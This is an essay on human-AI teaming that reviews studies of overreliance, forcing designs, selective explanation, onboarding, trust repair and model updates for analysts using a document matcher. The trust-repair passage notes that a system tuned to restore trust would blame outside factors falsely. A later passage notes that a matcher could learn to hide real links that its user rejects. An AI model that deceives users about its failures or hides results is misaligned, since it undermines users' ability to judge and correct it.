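In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended substitutes and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. One forcing design made workers answer before seeing the advice, another made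 them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
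| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance considerably, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy across the meals didn't improve either. The averages imply that when the AI was right, workers found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time in the ordinary designs and about 67 per cent in the forcing designs. This loss seems to have roughly cancelled the gain from resisting bad advice. If those rates held, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The five-point loss is a rough inference that the researchers didn't test, so the exact figure means little.

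Whether the forcing designs lowered satisfaction is less clear than summaries of the study suggest. Workers found these designs more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective designs annoy people, or that people who like a machine check it less.

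Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much each worker enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the workers who enjoyed such work most picked both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11 per cent of the time with forcing, compared with 2 per cent without it. The others' rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, not a significant change. Analysts may resemble the first group, but they work to deadlines, and waiting 30 seconds on each of 200 links would take an hour and 40 minutes.

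### Explanation on request

A button is the easiest form of forcing to build and probably the least irritating for the analyst. She doesn't see the machine's reasons until she asks for them, so they can't anchor her, and she spends no time on the ones she doesn't need. Hood's experiment with business analysts and editors suggests that people are more likely to finish a task when they can choose how much explanation they get.

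The three forcing designs in the meal experiment didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether clicking a button works as well as answering first.

The weakness of an explanation button is that people press it when they already have a doubt. If the analyst is sure that the importer and the engineer are the same man, and the machine reaches the same conclusion, she has no reason to press it. She then misses an explanation that could have revealed a conflicting date of birth. As a result, she will see few explanations for the errors that would surprise her.

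Higher stakes may not make people ask for explanations more often. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people requested AI advice much less often when money was at stake, and were more likely to override it. But the button in that experiment revealed advice rather than an explanation, and an analyst who distrusts a recommendation might well want to see the reasons for it.

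### Making the check cheap

The timing of an explanation matters less if the analyst can check it quickly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check a machine by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this view, many earlier explanations failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task.

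They tested this with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path crossed a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the path.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on following wrong suggestions |
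|---|---|
| Highlighted path in small and medium mazes | No clear reduction |
| Highlighted path in large mazes | Reduced |
| Path in words ("left, up, right") instead of a highlight | No better than having no explanation |
| Part of the path beyond a crossed wall in a different colour | Fell to zero among 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct large maze | Reduced |

In a small maze, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the coloured path saved them little effort. In a large maze, following the path was much easier than searching. The written directions gave the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. The result with the coloured path comes from an exploratory study with very few people, but it fits the pattern.

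For the analyst, a paragraph about why two surnames are similar is closer to the written directions, while showing both men's dates of birth side by side, with the source of each, is closer to the coloured path. The dates can be shown at any of the moments in the first table, because she can read them in seconds even when she is busy.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A false match between two men may contain no error as visible as a crossed wall. If neither document gives a date of birth, the machine can't make the match easy to check, and a tidy display of the matching details may only make the link look stronger.

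### When the machine is unsure or disagrees

A machine could save the analyst's attention by explaining only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried a version of this. Their machine gave arguments for both answers only when its confidence was below about 89 per cent, a threshold that split each set of 50 reviews in half. Seven of the machine's eight errors fell in the less confident half, so confidence was a good guide to where they were.

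As the last section described, this didn't make people more accurate. They still had to work out which doubtful answers were wrong. The trigger also didn't help them with the eighth error, which the machine had made with high confidence. That error was in some ways the most dangerous, because people saw only an argument for the wrong answer.

Explaining only when the machine disagrees with the analyst requires a first answer from her. In the earlier illustrative example, the machine was right on 80 of 100 cases and the analyst on 70. If the cases are yes-or-no questions and the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 38:

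| | Cases | What an explanation of the machine's answer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right, analyst wrong | 24 | Correct her |
| Machine wrong, analyst right | 14 | Talk her out of a correct answer |
| Both wrong | 6 | Nothing, because no disagreement triggers it |
| Both right | 56 | Nothing, and she saves the reading time |

This trigger is therefore better for correcting the analyst's errors than for revealing the machine's. In all 14 disagreements where the machine is wrong, she already has the right answer, and a persuasive explanation can only lead her away from it. When they disagree, it may be better to show her evidence for both answers or a colleague's opinion. Errors they share need a different safeguard, such as explanations for a random sample of the cases where they agree.

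A machine can also withhold its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on every decision or only on some. They told people about the selective policy but chose at random which decisions got no advice, so the advice was equally good in both conditions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while others tended to accept less. The researchers' analysis suggests that the AI's silence saved the self-described experts the effort of reconciling its advice with their own views.

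Analysts may react like those experts, which would favour a machine that explains less. But the "experts" were only people who rated their own financial knowledge highly, and all the advice they received was good. If a machine is sometimes wrong, analysts who accept its advice more readily could rely on it too much.

### Learning when a particular person needs advice

The best moment to explain may differ between two analysts looking at the same link, for example when only one of them needs help with the region's naming customs. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person decide. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this algorithm than with advice given at fixed points, and they responded more positively to the advice.

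*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes another method, TeamRules, which learns from a person's past decisions. It gives advice on a case only if one of its rules covers the case and the person has at least a 50 per cent chance of accepting the advice. In training, it looks for rules that minimise the errors that the person and machine are likely to make as a team, plus a penalty for each piece of advice that contradicts the person. The size of the penalty reflects how much contradiction she will tolerate.

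This penalty is reasonable, since someone who has to reconcile two views on every case will tire of it. But the acceptance threshold could prevent the machine from explaining itself when the analyst needs it most. If she has rejected every earlier warning about a favourite source, the algorithm may learn to stop giving them. An analyst should see a strong enough warning even if she will probably reject it.

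To learn when advice improves an analyst's decisions, both methods also need data on which links were real, not just which ones she accepted, and somebody has to find that out. An agency could train the algorithm on closed cases, but it would be assuming that she needs the same help on live ones.

### A rule for deciding when to explain

Each of these designs spends some of the analyst's time in the hope of preventing an error. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a general way to weigh the two. His example was LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. It estimated the probability, p, that the person wanted this help, and compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing:

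- Acting: p × (value of acting when the person wants help) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when she doesn't)
- Doing nothing: p × (value of doing nothing when she wants help) + (1 − p) × (value of doing nothing when she doesn't)

Let B be how much better it is to act than to do nothing when she wants help, and C how much worse it is when she doesn't. Acting and doing nothing have the same expected value when p × B = (1 − p) × C, which gives a threshold of p* = C / (B + C). The program should act when p, the probability that she wants help, is above this threshold.

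We can apply this to explanations with some invented numbers. Suppose a machine errs on 5 per cent of its alerts, and the analyst catches 20 per cent of those errors unaided and 50 per cent with an explanation. A missed error leads to 200 minutes of later work, and the explanation takes 2 minutes to read. The explanation lets the analyst catch an error they would otherwise miss in 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 per cent of alerts. It saves 198 minutes in those cases, after reading time, and wastes 2 minutes in the rest. The threshold for explaining is therefore 2 / (198 + 2), or 1 per cent of alerts. Since 1.5 per cent is above this, the machine should explain.

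The same comparison is easier to use in minutes per alert. An explanation is expected to save 0.05 × 0.30 × 200 = 3 minutes and takes 2 minutes to read. If the machine errs on only 2 per cent of alerts, the expected saving falls to 1.2 minutes, so it is better not to explain. With the other numbers fixed, explaining every alert is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 3.3 per cent.

But an explanation can also make the analyst reject good alerts, as forcing seems to have done in the meal experiment. The full rule is to explain when

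e × g × M > R + (1 − e) × r × L

where:

- e is the machine's error rate
- g is the increase in the share of errors the analyst catches
- M is the cost of a missed error
- R is the time needed to read the explanation and make any checks it prompts
- r is the increase in the share of right alerts she rejects
- L is the cost of rejecting a right alert

Suppose that wrongly rejecting an alert costs 60 minutes, because somebody has to find the link again later.

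| Error rate | Extra right alerts rejected | Saving from errors caught | Reading time | Cost of wrong rejections | Net gain per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 3.00 min | 2.00 min | 0 | +1.00 min |
| 2% | None | 1.20 min | 2.00 min | 0 | −0.80 min |
| 5% | 1 in 100 | 3.00 min | 2.00 min | 0.57 min | +0.43 min |
| 5% | 2 in 100 | 3.00 min | 2.00 min | 1.14 min | −0.14 min |

An explanation stops saving time if it leads analysts to reject just two more of every 100 correct alerts, because correct alerts are so much more common than wrong ones. At the five-point loss inferred from the meal experiment, mistaken rejections would add 2.85 minutes per alert, more than the time spent reading the explanation. An agency that measures only how many errors an explanation exposes could therefore adopt one that wastes its analysts' time.

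Under this rule, if the analyst can compare two dates of birth in 30 seconds, and doing so causes no wrong rejections, the explanation is also worthwhile at an error rate as low as 2 per cent.

### Waiting for a natural break

An explanation that interrupts the analyst takes more time than the reading itself, because she also has to find her place again. Suppose finding her place takes 5 minutes in the middle of a paragraph and no time between tasks. An explanation shown mid-paragraph then takes 7 minutes in total, which raises the threshold from 1 to 3.5 per cent. The explanation from the first calculation has a 1.5 per cent chance of making a difference, so it is worth showing when she finishes the paragraph but not before.

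This fits what the National Academies committee said about natural stopping points. The committee also imagined machines that would alert analysts by making a phone vibrate. A vibration is hard to ignore, and the analyst can't tell from it whether the alert can wait.

Horvitz recommended that programs consider delaying an action until it would be less distracting. To find a good moment for LookOut to offer help, he and his colleagues recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. The delay increased with message length until it levelled off, and LookOut used this pattern to time its offers. The delays were only seconds long, and the study didn't test whether better timing improved decisions.

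This is weak evidence about analysts. None of the experiments in this section compared an explanation at a natural break with the same explanation in the middle of a task. The radiologists who answered first saw the AI's output at something like a break, since they had finished their diagnoses, and they mostly disregarded it. People may find it convenient to read an explanation at the end of a task but be less willing to change their minds by then. For the warehouse link, a better time might be after the analyst has read both documents but before she starts to write. At the latest, she needs the explanation before she sends the assessment.

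### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works best when the machine can identify its doubtful outputs. Suppose it produces 1,000 alerts, 50 of them wrong, and the other numbers are as before, with no wrong rejections. The machine could explain all the alerts or only 200 of them.

| Alerts explained | Errors among them | Minutes saved | Minutes of reading | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
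| The 200 least certain, if confidence is a good guide | 40 | 2,400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| The 200 least certain, if confidence is no guide at all | 10 | 600 | 400 | 200 |

Selective explanation doubles the gain if the machine's confidence is informative; otherwise, most of the gain is lost. The trigger Bansal and colleagues used relied on adjusted confidence figures, and an agency should make the same adjustment using old cases before it lets a machine withhold explanations.

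Even with a good trigger, analysts may miss more errors in unexplained alerts than the table assumes. If they learn that the machine explains itself when its confidence is low, they may take silence as a sign that an alert is safe. In the second row, ten errors remain among the 800 unexplained alerts, and analysts would normally catch two of them. If they trust the silence so much that they catch none, the agency loses another 400 minutes.

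Horvitz's method also assumes that people know what they want. When LookOut's inference was uncertain, it could display "Would you like to schedule this meeting?", and the user knew the answer. An analyst can say whether she wants an explanation, but not whether she needs one, because that depends on whether the alert is wrong. So asking works less well for explanations than for scheduling.

The harm done by a mistake is the hardest part to estimate. A missed error might waste an afternoon's work, or it might lead the police to raid an innocent importer, and nobody can confidently convert such a raid into minutes. But an agency can calculate how harmful a missed error must be to justify an explanation. With a 5 per cent error rate and no wrong rejections, a 2-minute explanation is worthwhile if a missed error is worse than losing 2 / (0.05 × 0.30) = 133 minutes. At a 2 per cent error rate,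 the threshold is 333 minutes. The agency then has to decide only whether a mistake is worse than losing about two hours, or five and a half. A mistaken accusation against a named person almost certainly is, so the machine should explain even when it is rarely wrong. A mistake in sorting a backlog of routine shipping records may not be.

The increase in the catch rate is also unknown until somebody measures it, and it depends on the analyst, the explanation and the moment. If the explanation is a fluent paragraph that accompanies right and wrong links alike, the increase could be close to zero, and then reading the explanation would not be worth the time, however frequent or serious the errors were. An agency could estimate the increase by planting known errors in closed cases and giving the explanation to only some analysts. The same test would show how many good alerts the explanation leads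 analysts to reject.

Finally, the rule covers only what the machine should show the analyst unprompted. Under the tradecraft standards, she has to describe the sources and methods behind her judgement, however reliable the matcher is. So she needs to be able to open the explanation when she writes up the link, even if the machine shouldn't show it unprompted.

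## When to explain over weeks of working together

An analyst who has used the document matcher for three months doesn't need the same explanations as one who started using it this morning. Mueller and colleagues point out that instructions, explanations and experience shape a person's mental model of a system, and that this model determines what further explanation they need. A software update can also make an accurate mental model wrong.

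Hardly any experiments follow people for weeks. Most imitate one moment of a working relationship in a single session, usually with students or online workers.

### Before first use

The most useful thing to teach a new user is probably where the machine fails and where she does. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to write such lessons automatically. It needs old cases with known answers, people's own answers to them, and a record of when people chose to rely on the machine. It then works in four steps:

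1. Place the cases in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together.
2. Find groups of neighbouring cases where people rely on the machine but would do better alone, or the reverse.
3. Have a language model describe each group in words, and refine the description using counterexamples.
4. Teach people each description, with advice to use the machine's answer or ignore it.

The lessons therefore cover the mistakes people make about when to rely on the machine, including ignoring it when it is right. If analysts already distrust links from badly scanned reports, they don't need a lesson on those links.

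The researchers tested the method on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Each condition had 50 online participants, who each judged 20 images. Everyone first read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, such as 90 per cent on images with more than five traffic lights and 62 per cent on those with one to four.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
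| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with advice on each image | 79.9% |
| People with AI, with advice on each image but no lessons | 81.4% |

Only the lessons without further advice produced a significant improvement over using the AI with no lessons (p = 0.042). People who had taken them used the AI's answer on 25.5 per cent of images instead of 16.5 per cent, and took about 6 seconds per image instead of 8.

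Another group took lessons built with an older method that looks for the AI's errors, and scored 80.4 per cent. This was not a significant gain, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that their own choice of lessons mattered. But with 50 people in each group, the 2.2-point difference between the two groups' scores is too small to show that either set of lessons was better. The experiment supports the claim that lessons can help more strongly than the claim that these lessons are the best.

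Lessons made no difference in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. People alone were right 53 per cent of the time and the model 73 per cent. Together they reached 75 per cent without lessons and 74 per cent with them. The researchers suspect that the wide gap in ability left little to teach, and that the model's explanations often expressed uncertainty already.

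People also find it hard to work out these lessons for themselves. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants described where a simulated AI did well or badly. Only half described this correctly, and they went on to perform significantly better. An agency should therefore tell analysts about the AI's known weaknesses, then check their understanding by asking them to predict errors on new cases before they start live work.

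Onboarding can do harm if it also advertises the machine. Chu and Ragan (2025) gave people a simulated job-interview trainer and described its AI model as either basic or advanced. People who were told it was advanced agreed more with its outputs and were more willing to use them. A new analyst should learn that the matcher searches only last year's reports and often confuses transliterated names. Telling her that it uses the latest technology may make her less likely to check its matches.

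### The first sessions

An analyst will also draw conclusions from the first few links she sees, however good the onboarding. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) studied these first impressions in 110 students, who used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples.

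About half the students started with four rules that relied on the tool's strengths, and the rest with four that exposed its weaknesses. Everyone eventually checked all the rules. Within each group, about half also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each result and the tool's confidence in what it had detected.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. However, they underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in those estimates. Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes give people a better mental model but also make them overrely on the tool. Both effects can occur together because the mental model was better only about the tool's strengths. The two groups estimated its weaknesses about equally well, so students who started with successes were no better at knowing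 when to doubt it.

Explanations didn't remove the effect of order. Students correctly predicted the tool's output on new examples 60 per cent of the time with or without explanations, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. But those with explanations were more confident in their predictions. A new analyst who reads the reasons for every link might similarly think she understands the matcher before she does.

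Analysts may hold on to a bad first impression longer than these students would. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) compared people who knew a simulated classifier's subject matter with novices. Those who knew the subject trusted the classifier significantly less after seeing early errors, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more results.

First impressions may matter less when people check every output. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 713 online participants. A supposed AI model drew a box to mark the face in each blurred photograph, and people had six seconds to confirm or move it. In the first experiment, the model placed 60 per cent of 40 boxes correctly. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through for some people,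 fell from 80 to 40 for others, and stayed at 60 for the rest.

The order had little effect. When the model's box was wrong and the face was hard to see, the boxes of people who had seen more errors early overlapped the model's slightly less, by an average of 19 per cent compared with 24 per cent in the other groups. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were nearly identical across the groups.

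These people had to judge every box, and could usually see whether it was right. The students in the kitchen experiment chose which videos to open, so they could accept the tool's list without checking it. An analyst with an afternoon to sort 200 links is more like the students, and her first week with the matcher could well affect how many documents she opens later.

Nourani and colleagues recommend guided training in which designers choose the examples and their order. For the matcher, it would make sense to use closed cases and mix successes and failures from the start. If the matcher is wrong only once in 100 links, the training examples will need a much higher error rate, and analysts should know that the sample isn't typical.

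### Beginners and experts

Experience of the task also changes how useful an explanation is. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this in Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build with them. A software agent helped a person build a house by collecting resources and making parts. It chose its actions with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests leading to an action. The researchers compared three displays:

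- no explanation
- a short status message saying what the agent was doing
- the whole decision tree, with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions about them every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the agent's current decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its next ones.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house with the agent, once with each display. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the status message than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display covered the agent's guesses about what they were doing as well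 as its own choices.

The display that best helped people predict the agent therefore didn't help anyone build faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative partner would do, so reading the explanation took more time than it saved. But people rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its tree. An agency that chose a display by asking its analysts which they preferred could end up with one that slows them down.

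The experiment doesn't show that experienced analysts can do without explanations. The groups were small, and the researchers divided them only after seeing two clusters in the building times. The agent was reliably helpful, so the experiment measured the time people spent on explanations but gave them few errors to catch. Analysts also work more slowly than the participants did and can pause to read.

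The experts also knew the game but not the agent. A veteran analyst who has just received the matcher is in the same position. She probably doesn't need to be told why a shared freight company might matter, but she still needs to hear about the transliterated names. After a few months she may need only a short status line, with details available in one click, until something changes or goes wrong.

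### After a failure

Suppose the analyst learns that the matcher has treated two different men as one, and that she nearly reported an innocent importer. Robotics researchers call an attempt to restore trust after such an error *trust repair*. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists four common strategies: apology, denial, explanation and promise. In theory, an apology works by encouraging forgiveness and an explanation works by informing the person. Results for these strategies have been mixed so far.

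Some patterns recur. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that an apology that accepts blame can restore trust better than a denial, and that a denial can be worse than saying nothing. Apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate. A promise carries an extra risk, because trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks one than when it fails after a simpler repair. A developer should be sure that the matcher won't confuse two people again before promising this to analysts.

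*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot did not follow a person's directions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. This is a good reason not to choose explanations by how much trust they restore, since the matcher would then always blame the scanner, even when the scanner had worked perfectly.

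The same source reports that repairs didn't restore trust to its earlier level in experiments with repeated failures. Sometimes that is the right result. Suppose the matcher gets 95 per cent of links between ordinary names right, and 60 per cent of links between transliterated ones. If 200 of every 1,000 links involve transliterated names, it gets 880 of the 1,000 right, or 88 per cent.

An analyst who expected 95 per cent accuracy everywhere was too trusting. After the failure, she may expect 70 per cent everywhere, which is still too high for the transliterated names and much too low for the rest. An apology that returned her expectation to 95 per cent everywhere would bring back her original mistake. A useful explanation would lower her expectation for the 200 links with transliterated names and keep it at 95 per cent for the other 800, so her average trust should end up lower than it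 was before the failure.

There is little evidence on whether repair restores accurate expectations. *AI Apology* (2024), a critical review, finds some support for including an explanation in an apology but no consensus. One study it describes found that an explanation seemed to make people suspect less deceit, though the result wasn't statistically significant. Another compared three forms of explanation by their effects on trust, likeability, acceptance and intention to use the system. These are all attitudes, which could improve without people getting any better at predicting the system's next error. The evidence so far therefore supports repair only as a way to restore goodwill. Testing whether it also restores accurate expectations would mean asking people to predict errors on new cases before and after the repair.

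Timing may matter as well. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which more people followed a robot out of a building if the attempt at repair came during its failure rather than afterwards. An intelligence agency often can't act that quickly, because it may discover a false match months later. By then, other analysts may have used links with the same fault. The explanation should go to all of them and cover which links are affected and whether the developers have fixed the cause or only found it.

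### After a task

Teams can use an *after-action review* to look for such faults without waiting for a serious failure. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes how military teams do it. After a mission, team members review what happened, first individually and then together, using video, recorded communications and a log of events. They look for errors and usually sort the causes into perception, decision-making and execution.

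The three causes are easy to tell apart in the warehouse case. The matcher might have misread a surname on a scanned form, which is an error of perception. It might have read the name correctly but given too much weight to the freight company, which is an error of decision. Or it might have made a sound match and attached it to the wrong file, which is an error of execution. The analyst would need to watch for something different after each kind of error.

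Gu and colleagues built a tool for reviewing games of Minecraft that a person and a software agent have played together. It has four parts:

- Two synchronised videos show the game from the person's and the agent's points of view, with marks where the agent made a decision.
- A background document describes the task and what each player can do.
- A log records events, including the agent's state and actions.
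- A chat window lets the person question a language model, GPT-4, which receives the document, the log and the current time in the video.

In their example, the person notices that the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough to finish the house. She asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in, learns why it carried on, and can plan around that in the next game.

The tool exists, but Gu and colleagues haven't reported testing it on people. They propose an experiment in which participants would build a house three times, with or without a review after each round. The researchers could add faults to the agent and see whether participants detect them. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the case for this kind of review rests mainly on its use in human teams.

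The tool also depends on what the log contains. For the agent with a decision tree, the log records which branch it followed, so GPT-4 receives the real reason for an action. For a second agent, which runs on a language model, the researchers save its conversation with the person, which shows what the agent wrote and did but not necessarily why. Gu and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate. An analyst reviewing an agent's work should be able to open the log and see the searches the agent ran, the files it couldn't reach and the reports it discarded.

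A Minecraft team knows within 15 minutes whether it has built the house, but after an assessment, an analyst usually knows only what the machine did. Her review therefore has to focus on the process. Even if nobody ever learns where the pumps went, she can still find out that the agent never searched under the original spelling of a name.

### After an update

When the software changes, some of what an analyst has learned about it may no longer apply. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how well new versions of an AI system fit people's experience with the old one. It gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95 per cent accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on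 elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions with the more accurate system, because she still trusts it on those patients.

They tested this with the Marvin game described earlier. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. For some workers, Marvin kept some of its old errors and made no new ones. If it had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to mislabel objects it had labelled correctly before. Workers in the first group did better than they would have with no update, but those in the second did worse, even though their Marvin was also more accurate than before.

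The *compatibility score* measures how much of the old version's success survives an update. It is the number of cases that both versions get right, divided by the number that the old version got right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Take the analyst from the earlier example who knew the error boundary exactly. She got 94 of 100 cases right: the machine's 80, plus 70 per cent of the other 20. Here is what happens after two possible updates:

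| | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 links the old version got right | 80 | 68 |
| Right on the 20 links the old version got wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Accuracy of the new version | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility score | 80/80 = 1 | 68/80 = 0.85 |
| Analyst's right answers if she works as before | 94 | 82 |
| Analyst's right answers once she knows the new error boundary | 95.5 | 95.5 |

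After the incompatible update, she gets 12 fewer answers right, and she would now do better by accepting every link. Both updates would eventually help her if she could learn the new error boundary. The workers in the game could relearn it from their losses, but an analyst without such feedback could keep working as before, and getting 82 right, for as long as she uses the new version.

Developers can't count on updates being compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version performed better in every case, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Most updates involve a smaller increase in training data, so these scores may be lower than usual.

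Bansal and colleagues also changed the training to make updates more compatible. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the new version is. They instead minimised L + λD, where D counts the loss again on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those cases get. Raising λ improved compatibility and at first reduced accuracy only slightly, but further increases reduced it more.

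### When the model changes every few months

An agency that buys its language models can't usually change how the supplier trains them. But it can run the old and new versions on the same closed cases before switching, calculate the score and look at the new errors. It could then group those errors and teach analysts about them, much as Mozannar and colleagues did with their lessons. Bansal and colleagues warn that frequent retraining takes up experts' time, and that a change may be too complicated to summarise in a way people understand. If so, the agency has a reason to skip some updates.

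The compatibility score becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose the old version is right on 970 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 985. Even if all 15 of the new version's errors fall on cases the old one got right, the score is still 955/970, or about 0.98. Yet everything the analyst had learned about where the machine fails would be out of date. For accurate models, an agency should also report the share of the new version's errors that the old one did not make, which is 100 per cent in this example.

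With language models, somebody also has to decide whether a paragraph counts as right, and the same model may answer the same question differently on another day. Comparing two runs of the old version would show how much of the apparent change between versions comes from this variation.

Analysts also need to know that an update has happened. In the second experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, three groups each corrected 40 boxes from a model that was 40, 60 or 80 per cent accurate. The researchers then told them that the model had been updated with users' feedback and showed them all the same 40 new boxes, 60 per cent of which were correct. The groups agreed with the model about equally this time and gave it similar ratings. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update.

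That is encouraging, but every group heard about the update, so we can't tell from the experiment what happens after an unannounced one. People could also see most of the new errors. A notice that "the matcher has been updated" might make an analyst more careful in general, but she wouldn't learn from it which names to check.

Announcements are harder when a system learns from the analyst, because every correction could move the error boundary a little. A developer could collect the corrections and apply them once a month, after testing the new version on closed cases. Allowing corrections may also make people trust a system less and think it less accurate, as happened in an experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan that Pesenti and colleagues cite.

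If each analyst trains her own copy of the matcher, a colleague's warning about transliterated names may not apply to hers. But her copy only has to stay compatible with her own habits. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* if the new version is still right in every case where the old one was right and the person trusted it. New errors on links she always checks would do her little harm. The developer would need to know which links she trusts, and her record of opened documents might partly show this.

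Her corrections may also be wrong, which is a harder problem. Like the advice algorithms in the last section, the matcher may learn to stop showing links she keeps rejecting, even if they are real. It would then seem more accurate to her because its results matched her judgments more often, and she would have fewer chances to discover her mistake. An agency could catch this by still showing her a small sample of the links that the new version would hide.
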